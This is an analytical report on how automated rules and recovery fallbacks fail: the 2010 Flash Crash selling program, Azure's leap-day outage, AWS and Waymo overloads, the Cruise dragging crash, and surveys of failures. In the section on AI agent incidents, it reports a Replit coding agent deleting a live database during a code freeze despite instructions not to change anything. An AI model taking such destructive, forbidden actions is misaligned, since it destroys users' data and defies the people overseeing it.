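Suppose other people trade 1,000 contracts a minute, and the program sells 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. In a calm market, a fast trader buys each contract from the program and sells it to someone who wants to keep it, so each contract the program sells adds 2 to the volume. In a nervous market the fast traders sell to each other, and each contract changes hands 11 times within the minute. The program's sales then develop like this:

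| Minute | Sales when each contract trades twice | Sales when each contract trades 11 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 106 | 179 |
| 3 | 109 | 267 |
| 4 | 110 | 355 |

Sales settle at about 110 a minute in the calm market but nearly quadruple in four minutes in the nervous one, even though no additional buyers arrive. If each contract changes hands k times, every contract sold in one minute causes 0.09 × k further sales in the next, so sales grow without limit once k exceeds 1/0.09, or about 11.

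Lehalle's idealised account of the crash has a similar loop that passes through the stock market. Market makers, firms that continually buy and sell while holding little, bought the futures and protected themselves by selling shares. Other market makers bought most of those shares and protected themselves by selling futures. If lasting buyers take a fraction q at each of the two steps, (1 − q)² of the original sale returns to the futures market after one round trip. Over unlimited round trips, the total volume per contract sold is 1/(1 − (1 − q)²), which exceeds 11 only if q is below roughly 5 per cent. The rule is therefore fairly safe until lasting buyers have almost disappeared, when it becomes dangerous.

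The regulators' staffs found that between 2.45.13 and 2.45.27, high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The E-mini fell 1.7 per cent in those seconds. The selling program had responded to the higher volume by selling faster. At 2.45.28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, during which traders could enter orders but not complete them. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

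#### Did the program cause the crash?

CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini market, replied the day after the report's release that the order was legitimate and too small to blame for the fall in prices. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of that day's volume. The seller sold more than half of them while prices were rising, and it accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

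The order's share of the day's volume is a poor measure of the strain on the market, because most of that volume came from traders who would not keep what they bought. Using records of every E-mini trade, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the accounts they classed as intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them from 3 to 6 May, so buyers willing to hold the contracts for longer had to take the rest. The order's size does not fully explain the fall in prices, however. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) predicted from its size that prices would fall by 0.61 per cent, but they fell by 5.12 per cent. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may have magnified its effect. If so, the fault would lie with the rule rather than the order, but their estimate is equally consistent with other causes.

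CME is right about the timing. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, and the other 40,000 cannot have caused a fall that was already over. But the first 35,000 mattered, because during the decline investors other than intermediaries sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while lasting buyers took only about 50,000. Without the program, the other sellers would have sold roughly 45,000, which the buyers could have absorbed if everyone else had behaved the same way. That condition is doubtful, because traders react to each other.

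The figure of less than 5 per cent is also consistent with the program selling faster and faster, because a rule based on the previous minute's volume lags when trading accelerates. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, a sale of 9 per cent of the old volume is only 4.5 per cent of the new.

Researchers disagree even about how the program placed its orders. According to *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Nanex, which sells market data, concluded that the program always waited for buyers to accept its price. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price. Kirilenko and colleagues cite both findings.

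In another paper called *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen propose that arbitrage between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally buy in a market where the price is low and sell where it is higher, which connects a large seller to buyers elsewhere. If they withdraw, as Menkveld (2017) puts it in a summary, "A large seller only meets local buyers." The paper presents the evidence for this breakdown as suggestive. In 2015 the CFTC alleged that Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, had also contributed to the crash with large sell orders he never meant to complete, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

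*Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) reports that in a simulated market, whether prices crashed depended critically on the seller's share of volume and the interval between its orders. This makes it plausible that the volume rule contributed to the crash, though a simulated market includes only the reactions its designers built into it.

The program was probably one of several causes. The day after the report's release, CFTC Commissioner Bart Chilton said there was "no one culprit" (Chilton 2010, *Crash Cart*). The sources are also not fully independent. The staff report drew on an early version of the analysis by Kirilenko and colleagues, all of whom had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. Two academic papers cited here share an author, Kyle, and CME was defending its own market.

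The rule had a gap regardless of how this dispute is resolved. The fund company presumably wanted a reasonable price as well as a completed sale, but its program kept selling while the price fell by more than 5 per cent. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that such an event can be extremely costly for the seller, so the omission could have harmed the fund company even if it affected nobody else.

#### Pauses and penny prices

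Many trading firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved too far, so that people could check for errors. Each pause made sense for the firm that used it, but when many firms paused at about 2.45 p.m., some shares had almost no buyers left. Market makers had a duty to keep offering both to buy and to sell, and some had met it with token offers far from any realistic price. Orders to sell at the best available price were matched with these offers, and some shares sold for a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40 p.m.

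The regulators changed the market's rules rather than the selling program. From June 2010 they tested a rule that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five minutes. They began with the companies in the S&P 500 and extended the test in September. Pausing everyone at once gives buyers time to return, whereas a firm that pauses alone only removes its own offers.

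### Three kinds of gap

Slack's scaler, like the ticket agency's program, relied on a signal whose meaning changed. Telling waiting servers from idle ones required another measurement, the share of threads in use.

Interactive Brokers' system received an unambiguous and correct price, minus $37.63, and discarded it. The repair was to accept values outside the assumed range and to find every rule that relied on that range. The assumption that prices stay above zero affected the display, order entry, account valuation and, less obviously, the margin formula.

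The fund company's program did not take price into account, though any trader could see it. Adding it would take one line, such as an instruction to stop selling if the price falls 2 per cent in five minutes. But the company was selling to protect itself against a falling market, and a program that stops whenever the market falls would leave it exposed. Somebody has to decide how low a price to accept in order to finish the sale, and a programmer cannot make that decision alone.

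The three failures also differ in how easily a test would have found them. Entering a negative price in CME's test system would have exposed the broker's fault before any customer lost money. Slack knew the date in advance, but a realistic rehearsal would have had to run through its supplier's hubs. The selling program would have been harder still to test. Replaying an earlier day's trading would have made it look safe, because the feedback consisted of traders' reactions to the program's sales, which a recording would not include.

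## Incident reports on systems that run machines and repair themselves

A system that runs thousands of machines needs a rule for what to do when one stops responding, such as restarting it, moving its work elsewhere or calling a person. These recovery rules work well when machines fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, as they do nearly every day. But a leap day or a power cut can cause the same fault in many machines at once. The rule may then move work to machines with the same fault, or call a person who is already receiving calls about hundreds of other machines.

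### Azure, 29 February 2012

Microsoft divided Azure's servers into clusters of about 1,000, each managed by a program called the fabric controller. Customers' software ran in virtual machines, simulated computers that can share a server. A guest agent inside each virtual machine reported to a host agent on the server, and the host agent reported to the fabric controller.

Microsoft's own analysis of the outage traces it to a certificate that the guest agent had to create before it could connect to the host agent. The certificate lasted a year, and the guest agent found its expiry date by adding one to the year. From midnight Universal Time, or 4 p.m. on 28 February on the American west coast, this gave the impossible date 29 February 2013. The failure then went through these steps:

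1. The guest agent failed to create its certificate and shut down.
2. The host agent waited 25 minutes for a connection, then restarted the virtual machine.
3. After three such waits, 75 minutes in all, the host agent reported the server's hardware as faulty.
4. The fabric controller took the server out of use and recreated its virtual machines on healthy servers.
5. The recreated virtual machines needed new certificates, so the same failure began there.

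The date error explains only the first step. The larger gap was in the third, where the host agent treated three starts without contact from the guest agent as proof of broken hardware. This rule applied only to virtual machines that had not yet run any customer's software, so customer error could not be the cause. The designers assumed that a guest agent with a software problem would report an error, but this one shut down before it could connect. A defective new version of the agent could have failed in the same way on any day of the year.

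The gap also put working virtual machines at risk. A virtual machine already running on 28 February had a valid certificate and could have kept running through the leap day. But if a new virtual machine on the same server failed three times, the fabric controller moved the running one, which then needed a new certificate that it could not create.

#### The threshold

Suppose every faulty server sends virtual machines to five healthy ones. Five more servers fail 75 minutes after the first, followed by another 25, 125 and 625 at 75-minute intervals. Five hours after the first failure, 781 of the cluster's 1,000 servers are out of use.

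As a safeguard against this, Microsoft's fabric controller counted the servers out of use and, when the count reached a threshold, stopped all automatic healing and software updates in the cluster until people could investigate. With a threshold of 30, the spread in the example would end at 31 servers.

The threshold works without information about certificates or dates, because a high count is evidence of a shared cause. If each of 1,000 servers has a one-in-1,000 chance of a hardware fault on any day, and the faults are independent, ten or more will fail on the same day about once in nine million days. Software faults that affect many servers are far more common than that. Ten failures on one day therefore almost certainly have a common cause, and moving their work to an eleventh server is unlikely to help.

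Microsoft built the threshold specifically to contain software faults that spread through healing, so its engineers had foreseen this type of failure. They accounted for it in the rule for the cluster but not in the rule for a single server.

It is less clear how much damage the healing did. Many clusters were in the middle of a software update, so they hit the bug immediately and reached the threshold exactly 75 minutes after midnight Universal Time. That is just long enough for one round of three waits, so the servers that brought those clusters to the threshold must have failed before any virtual machine moved by healing could fail on its new server. The fault spread more slowly in other clusters, and Microsoft does not separate the failures caused by healing from those caused by ordinary new virtual machines.

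Developers found the bug at 6.38 p.m. Seventeen minutes later Microsoft stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing virtual machines, a step it had never taken before. Most applications that ran on several virtual machines stayed available, some with less capacity. The engineers began sending a corrected guest agent to all clusters soon after 2 a.m., but in seven clusters they also installed an incompatible networking component, which disconnected every virtual machine in those clusters.

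Microsoft promised to test better for date errors, to make the system distinguish a failed guest agent from failed hardware, and to raise an alarm sooner than 75 minutes after the first failure. Distinguishing agent failures from hardware failures also helps with agent faults unrelated to dates, whereas correcting the date calculation would have prevented only a repeat on the next leap day.

### Amazon's health checks, 20 October 2025

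Some of Amazon's load balancers had no comparable limit in October 2025, when they removed working capacity during a long outage in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a timing fault in the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service. Shortly before midnight on 19 October, the software deleted every address for the service's main entry point in the region. Engineers restored the addresses by 2.25 a.m., but AWS's systems for starting new servers depended on DynamoDB and took much longer to recover. One of them, which sends each new server its network settings, had a large backlog.

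Like Slack's, these load balancers stop sending requests to any machine that fails a health check. That morning the checking system began using new servers before their network settings had fully arrived, so some healthy machines failed their checks. The results alternated between failure and success, so the system kept removing machines and returning them. This extra work delayed the checks, and the delay triggered another rule that takes capacity in an entire zone (a separate group of data centres) out of service. If the remaining zones could not carry the load, customers' connections failed.

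A failed check can mean that the machine is broken or that the checker cannot reach it. If only one machine out of hundreds fails a check, a good guess is that it is broken, but if many fail together, the cause is more likely to be something they share. Slack's load balancers had an exception for many machines failing at once.

At 9.36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal of zones, and the healthy machines came back into service. AWS reports that this resolved the connection errors. The timing supports its account, because network settings did not return to normal until an hour later. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the same document also says the errors ended at 2.09 p.m., when the engineers switched the automatic removal back on. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way, which, like Azure's threshold, does not depend on identifying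 the cause.

Another recovery rule had failed earlier that night. A program must keep renewing a lease, a kind of registration, on each of AWS's physical servers. The leases gradually ran out while the database was unavailable. When the database returned, the program tried to replace them all, but there were so many that its attempts expired before it could complete them. It put the expired attempts back in the queue and made no progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. From 4.14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program, and by 5.28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

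Nothing in AWS's account suggests that anyone could have predicted the timing fault. A long outage of the database, whatever its cause, was easier to foresee because so many AWS services depend on it. Engineers can also rehearse recovering from one, and AWS is building a set of tests for this purpose.

### Waymo, 20 December 2025

Two months later, another queue of requests grew too long and left driverless taxis stopped in the streets of San Francisco. A fire at an electricity substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's rule for traffic lights without power was that its cars should treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But a car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm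 that it should proceed, and it waits for the answer.

In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The company detected dark traffic signals as early as noon, but its cars had no notable difficulty with them for about five hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending many more requests for confirmation than usual, and the answers slowed down. Some cars stood at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

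The omitted case was a large number of cars requesting confirmation at once. Those five hours are the best evidence that it was not a dark signal. The cars already had a rule for dark signals, and it worked while remote workers could answer promptly.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how suddenly such a rule can fail. Suppose remote workers can answer 30 requests a minute from the blackout area, and each car there drives for six minutes between requests. With 180 cars, the workers receive 180/6 = 30 requests a minute and can just keep up. With N cars, where N is more than 180, they still answer only 30 a minute, so each car gets an answer every N/30 minutes. It spends six of those minutes driving and the rest waiting:

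wait = N/30 − 6

With 300 cars, the wait is 4 minutes and 120 cars are standing still at any moment. With 600 cars, the wait is 14 minutes and 420 are standing still. A test with one car or 100 cars would show no wait.

#### The stops and the hotline

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. The company says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the backlog accounts for only part of the total. Waymo declined to give such figures at a public conference with the regulator on 9 January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It disclosed them three weeks later.

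*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

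The hotline was a second fallback for cars that remote workers had not managed to move, and it became overloaded at the same time. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo also blamed the hotline delays on the surge in requests from cars. SFMTA admits that its records were not meant for measuring the cars' effects, and that those effects are hard to separate from the outage's. The individual delays are better evidence than the total of 42, because dispatch records give the time and place of each delay.

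Waymo had some warning before the blackout. In June 2025, during an earlier emergency, dispatchers made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its fleet had grown since then, but the company said only after the blackout that it was refining the procedure to match its current scale.

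In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith calls the road conditions that evening "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications, a warning specific enough for an engineer to know what to test.

#### Backlog or lost connection

Another possible cause is that the cars lost their connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Smith had raised the same possibility before Waymo published its explanation. Without a connection, a car's request for help goes unanswered no matter how many people are available.

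The five quiet hours fit a backlog better than an immediate loss of contact. Contact could still have been lost later, because the batteries at mobile masts can run down several hours into a power cut. Both causes may have contributed, since CBS News also reports that Waymo said the system was overwhelmed.

Smith suggests two further causes. A poor method of sorting and assigning requests can make delays longer than a shortage of workers alone would. Some stalled cars also blocked others, so answering one car may not have helped until another moved. Smith thinks this is hard to resolve for a company that treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system. Fortune (2025) reports a similar opinion from Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars and saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure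 in the cars.

#### The repair and the next emergency

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. If this lengthened the time between each car's requests in the example from 6 minutes to 30, the same workers could keep up with 900 cars instead of 180.

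An earthquake could damage roads, start fires, force evacuations and knock out traffic signals, and cars might request guidance on all of these. Koopman argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after Waymo's poor response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. SFMTA points out that the city has been preparing for a major earthquake for years, and that fires from gas leaks and the loss of important roads are foreseeable. It wants companies to write emergency plans, test them with the city and update them as their fleets grow.

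Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, takes nearly the opposite view. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blames regulators for requiring one. He argues that less human involvement would make the cars safer. That would remove the queue, but also a check on cars that misjudge a junction. The record of 7,000 crossings does not show whether the cars would be safer with less human involvement, because it includes crossings that a remote worker had confirmed.

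Waymo apologised at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 for being hard to reach during the outage. It said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not give numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company had about 3,000 cars across the country, and Waymo (2026) reported about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in mid-February, or one for every 43 cars. KQED adds that from 1 July 2026 a state law would require companies to connect first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds.

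Waymo cars were then involved in gridlock on the Fourth of July, a date known in advance. Afterwards the mayor asked the state for new standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The gridlock does not prove that the blackout repair failed, because crowds and closed streets can stop cars without any backlog of requests.

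### Cruise, 2 October 2023

A driverless car that pulls over after a crash can do more harm than one that stops and blocks an ambulance. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

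Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a single timeline. The car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

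Engineers call the goal of an automated car's fallback a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after an ordinary side collision, but any movement is dangerous if a person is under the car.

The car had lost track of the pedestrian shortly before it hit her and had braked for an unidentified object. She was then so close that the car's body mostly hid her from its laser sensors. A side camera still showed her feet and lower legs, which the software briefly detected but did not recognise. Remote workers connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. The car stopped when a spinning wheel triggered another fallback. Without that fallback, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. Like Azure's threshold, the fallback responded to a symptom and did not need a correct diagnosis.

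Cruise's fallback failed with only one car involved, not because many units needed it at once. But like the other recovery rules, it depended on something that the original problem had already affected. Azure's fabric controller moved virtual machines to servers that ran the same faulty guest agent. Waymo's stalled cars depended on remote workers whom other cars had already overloaded. Cruise's car had to identify what it had hit, and the collision had put the pedestrian where its best sensors could not detect her.

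The crash can also be explained as a failure of perception. If the car had classified the collision correctly, it would presumably have made an emergency stop, so the recovery rule was arguably complete and only its input was wrong. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, but a sensor system can work as designed and still misread a scene, so this finding does not rule out either explanation. Koopman points out that the car had recent evidence of a person who had probably been hit and then disappeared from its tracking. He argues that it should have needed a remote worker's permission before moving again. On this view, the rule was incomplete because it did not cover a collision that the car could not interpret with confidence.

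Cruise's staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive called the accident an "extremely rare event". A designer only had to foresee that somebody might be under the car after a collision, though both descriptions may be fair for the exact sequence, in which one vehicle throws a person under another. Koopman argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

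The investigators were not independent of Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The findings against Cruise are therefore the most credible, including the wrong classification and Exponent's admission that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking.

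The reports do not explain why Cruise let a car move so soon after a collision. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic could have motivated the design. If he is right, Cruise made its cars clear the road sooner after minor collisions but increased the danger to anyone trapped underneath.

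## What surveys of many failures count

To go beyond single incidents, one regulator and several research teams have collected many failures and sorted them by cause.

### Specifications in industrial control

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is a booklet on the control systems that run industrial equipment. HSE is the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety, and its analysis of incidents has not changed since the first edition in 1995. It classified 34 incidents by the stage of the system's life at which the main cause arose. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentages, which imply these numbers of incidents:

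| Stage | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

An inadequate specification may contain a specification gap. O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the book *What Went Wrong?*, describes an alarm that sounded if the pressure in a firefighting water supply fell. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up, so the alarm didn't sound. The designers wanted to know whether water was available but measured pressure instead.

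A specification can also be inadequate because it contains a wrong value or contradicts itself. An omitted case can also enter later, when somebody changes a plant without reconsidering its alarms. The share of incidents involving omitted cases could therefore be higher or lower than the 44 per cent attributed to specification. HSE says its case studies show that "obvious defects could have been prevented", which suggests that it chose them for their lessons. Even if it had drawn its 34 incidents at random, the true share attributed to specification could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 61 per cent.

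### Errors the software had already signalled

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied five widely used systems that store or process data on many machines. They drew a random sample of 198 severe failures, all from 2010 or later, from the projects' bug records. Two people investigated each failure separately before agreeing on its cause. They classed 48 of these as catastrophic because all or most users lost normal access to the system.

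In 44 of those 48, or 92 per cent, the software had detected a problem that need not have been fatal and had signalled it as an error. The code that was supposed to deal with the error, called an error handler, then did the wrong thing. An error handler is a small fallback, and these fallbacks failed in several ways:

- In 25 per cent of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only logged it.
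- In 8 per cent, it shut down the whole system because it treated a minor error like a serious one.
- In 2 per cent, it contained a programmer's note such as "TODO" where the response should have been.
- In 23 per cent, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the handler would have exposed it.
- In 34 per cent, the mistake was harder to find.

One of the unfinished handlers was for a rare restart of a program that manages other programs. When the restart happened, a user had to log in to 4,000 machines one by one to stop the stuck jobs.

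Yuan and colleagues concluded that developers were good at anticipating errors but "often simply sloppy" in handling them. This suggests that carelessness, more than the effort required, explains at least the simplest mistakes. In one failure that lost data, the fix was a single line that made the program try again, although a line that is easy to write may still take effort to think of and test.

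Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out errors that were handled correctly, so the 92 per cent figure does not measure how often error handlers fail. A system that signals a million errors a year and handles 99.999 per cent of them correctly would still have ten failures, all from mishandled errors.

Comparing failures within the sample is more informative. Only 25 per cent of the 150 non-catastrophic failures, or about 38, involved a mishandled error. Of the roughly 82 failures that involved a mishandled error, 44 (54 per cent) were catastrophic, compared with 4 of the remaining 116 or so (3 per cent). Both groups contain only failures that somebody reported, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

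### Overloads that outlast their cause

Some rules cause trouble even though programmers completed and tested them, because they help on ordinary days and do harm during an overload. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied overloads that continue after the original cause has gone. They call these metastable failures. One of their examples is a database with a cache, a fast store of recent answers:

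1. The database can answer 300 requests a second. The cache answers 90 per cent of requests by itself, so together they can serve 3,000 a second.
2. The cache restarts and loses its contents.
3. All 3,000 requests a second now go to the database, which is ten times what it can handle, and they time out.
4. The cache can only store answers that arrive, so it stays empty.
5. If users' programs automatically repeat failed requests, the load rises further.
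6. The cache is running again, but the overload continues until engineers turn away enough requests for the database to catch up.

Huang and colleagues proved that a system always recovers by itself once the cause has gone if its normal load is below

normal capacity / w

where w is the largest factor by which an overload can multiply the work, including any loss of capacity. Suppose a service can handle 900 requests a second, and each user's program repeats a failed request at most twice. Then w is 3 and the safe level is 300 a second. With a normal load of 600, the service works well on ordinary days and seems to have a third of its capacity to spare. But if a brief fault makes every request fail, the load becomes 600 × 3 = 1,800. The servers can then spend all their time on requests that users' programs have already abandoned, so the requests keep failing after the fault ends. If programs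 may repeat requests without limit, no load is safe.

Operators usually run above the safe level because it is cheaper than keeping spare capacity. One group of database servers in the study ran at 10 to 30 per cent of capacity. It recovered by itself from a large overload, and the incident lasted about ten minutes.

The researchers searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, though some were only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. They added one from inside Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. Repeated requests kept more than half of the publicly reported overloads going. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs triggered about 45 per cent, and surges in load about 35 per cent. Several incidents had more than one trigger.

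The study found that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. This is the closest it comes to measuring how often such failures happen, but the figure covers only one company's worst outages. AWS's trouble with expired leases in October 2025 seems to fit the same pattern.

### What practitioners report

People who build self-managing systems also see the days when nothing goes wrong. For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues invited 355 software practitioners from their professional networks to answer a questionnaire, and 184 did. Of these, 100 had worked with such a system. Among those 100, 48 said they had rarely or never faced risks in engineering them, 34 said sometimes, and 18 said frequently or more often.

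Respondents mentioned 66 risks, which Weyns and colleagues sorted into 20 faults, 16 difficulties in development or operation, 16 effects on qualities such as speed and safety, and 14 effects on the business, such as higher costs. The category closest to omitted cases, difficulty in managing an uncertain environment, had six mentions. One respondent feared "underestimating environment variability". Another warned that a series of automatic actions, each acceptable by itself, could cause an outage worse than the original problem.

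Extensive testing was the most frequently mentioned way to reduce risks (15 mentions), followed by careful design (eight), monitoring of the running system (six), and code review and human supervision (four each). Only two answers mentioned fixed limits on what a system may do, but such a limit, like the one that stopped Azure's automatic healing in 2012, can help with a condition nobody thought to test.

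These figures count what people thought to write in a text box. Engineers who have never encountered a rare condition are unlikely to name it, so the six mentions are weak evidence of how common omitted cases are. The categories also mix causes with effects, since a wrongly set threshold is a fault that can also slow a system down and raise its costs.

### Incidents with AI agents

The newest counts concern AI agents, which use software tools to act for people. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026, drawn from 17 types of source, with duplicate reports merged. In 92 of the records, the system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those failures did real harm.

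Even without an attacker, an automated system can fail in a case its instructions cover. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

Kumar and colleagues warn that their percentages describe what people disclosed, not the risk of using an agent. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24 per cent involved real harm. When the researchers left out the ten largest publishers of such reports, the figure rose to 40 per cent.

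*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 695 failures between agents and the people who used or encountered them. Before collecting these, the researchers compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two public databases. One had 20 and the other had 16, but only six were in both, so together they had 30 different incidents. If incidents entered the two databases independently, the usual estimate of the total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. But both databases rely on public reports, so they probably overlap more than independent ones would, which would make the true total higher.

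*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) counts software faults rather than incidents. The researchers collected 13,602 documented faults from 40 systems and analysed a sample of 385 in depth to build a scheme that sorts faults by type, symptom and root cause. In a survey of 145 developers, 83.8 per cent said the scheme covered the faults they had met. This supports the scheme for familiar faults, but developers cannot confirm that it covers faults they have never noticed.

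### Why the figures cannot be pooled

HSE classified 15 of its 34 incidents as specification errors, and Yuan and colleagues found mishandled errors in 44 of their 48 catastrophic failures. Combining these counts into 59 of 82, or 72 per cent, is meaningless because the two surveys classified failures differently. HSE classified each incident by when its main cause arose, while Yuan and colleagues looked for the last point at which the software could have contained the problem, whatever had started it. If a specification did not state how to respond to an error, the resulting failure could belong in both groups.

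How Azure's leap-day outage is classified depends on the survey's scheme. HSE's method could assign it to specification, because the rule for detecting broken hardware did not cover a program that shut down before it could report, or equally to implementation, because the date calculation was faulty. The outage would probably not count as metastable, and Kumar and colleagues would exclude it because no AI agent was involved.

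The samples also come from different sources. Yuan and colleagues used bug records and found that 98 per cent of the failures were guaranteed to appear on three machines or fewer. Huang and colleagues used public reports of severe outages, in which the load on the entire service matters. Each result is sound for its own sample, but neither shows what share of all failures a small test would find.

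All the incident collections leave out successes, and they rarely include near misses. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* excludes any event without an actual failure or harm. Suppose six companies report leap-day outages, and five of them had not tested for the date. Those reports alone can't show whether testing helped, because that depends on how many companies tested and how many did not. If 100 had tested and 100 had not, the failure rate was 1 per cent with testing and 5 per cent without. If 40 had tested and 200 had not, the rate was 2.5 per cent in both groups.

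### Hindsight and records made beforehand

Hindsight bias affects surveys because the people who classify failures already know how each one ended. After almost any accident, an investigator can write the sentence that the specification should have contained, so they can nearly always cite "inadequate specification" as a cause. A second investigator can catch careless mistakes but is open to the same bias, because they also know the outcome.

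A record made before the event protects against this bias. *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) has the best such records. In all but one case, the developers had already written code to check for the error. That code identified the exact condition, and an engineer could have forced the error in a test. The evidence is strongest for the 58 per cent of catastrophic failures that simple tests of the error handlers would have exposed. Yuan and colleagues published their diagnosis of each failure, so others can check the classification.

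Forty of the 48 catastrophic failures were in systems written in Java, which requires programmers to write handlers for many types of error, so a programmer may have written an empty handler only because the language required it, without thinking about the error. An empty handler still passes the test, because the test depends on what an engineer could have read.

The metastable failures were partly foreseeable. An engineer can know the limit on repeated requests, the capacity and the normal load beforehand, and could sometimes calculate the safe level of load from them. But Huang and colleagues point out that operators of large systems cannot work out the effects of every condition and have to guess how much risk they are running. Engineers could also learn from earlier outage reports that repeated requests can prolong an overload, but that general warning is not enough to identify which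 service to test.

HSE's percentages don't show what anyone knew before an accident. The practitioners' answers were recorded in advance, but "underestimating environment variability" is too vague to test.

Kumar and colleagues' registry could serve as evidence that attacks were foreseeable. It includes 285 weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, all but five without real harm. If an attacker later exploits one of them, the earlier entry is a warning with a date on it, from which an engineer could have learned what to try. Most of the 92 failures without an attacker had already done harm when they were recorded, so their entries come too late to show that anyone could have foreseen them.

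## Tests of methods for finding omitted cases

Engineers can look for omitted cases before a system encounters them. They can start from a written goal and work out how it could fail, or they can run the system, or a simulation of it, under unusual conditions. These methods are most valuable when they reveal a case that nobody has listed. A method that can only sort cases already listed is still useful, but it depends entirely on the list.

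### Deriving obstacles from a goal

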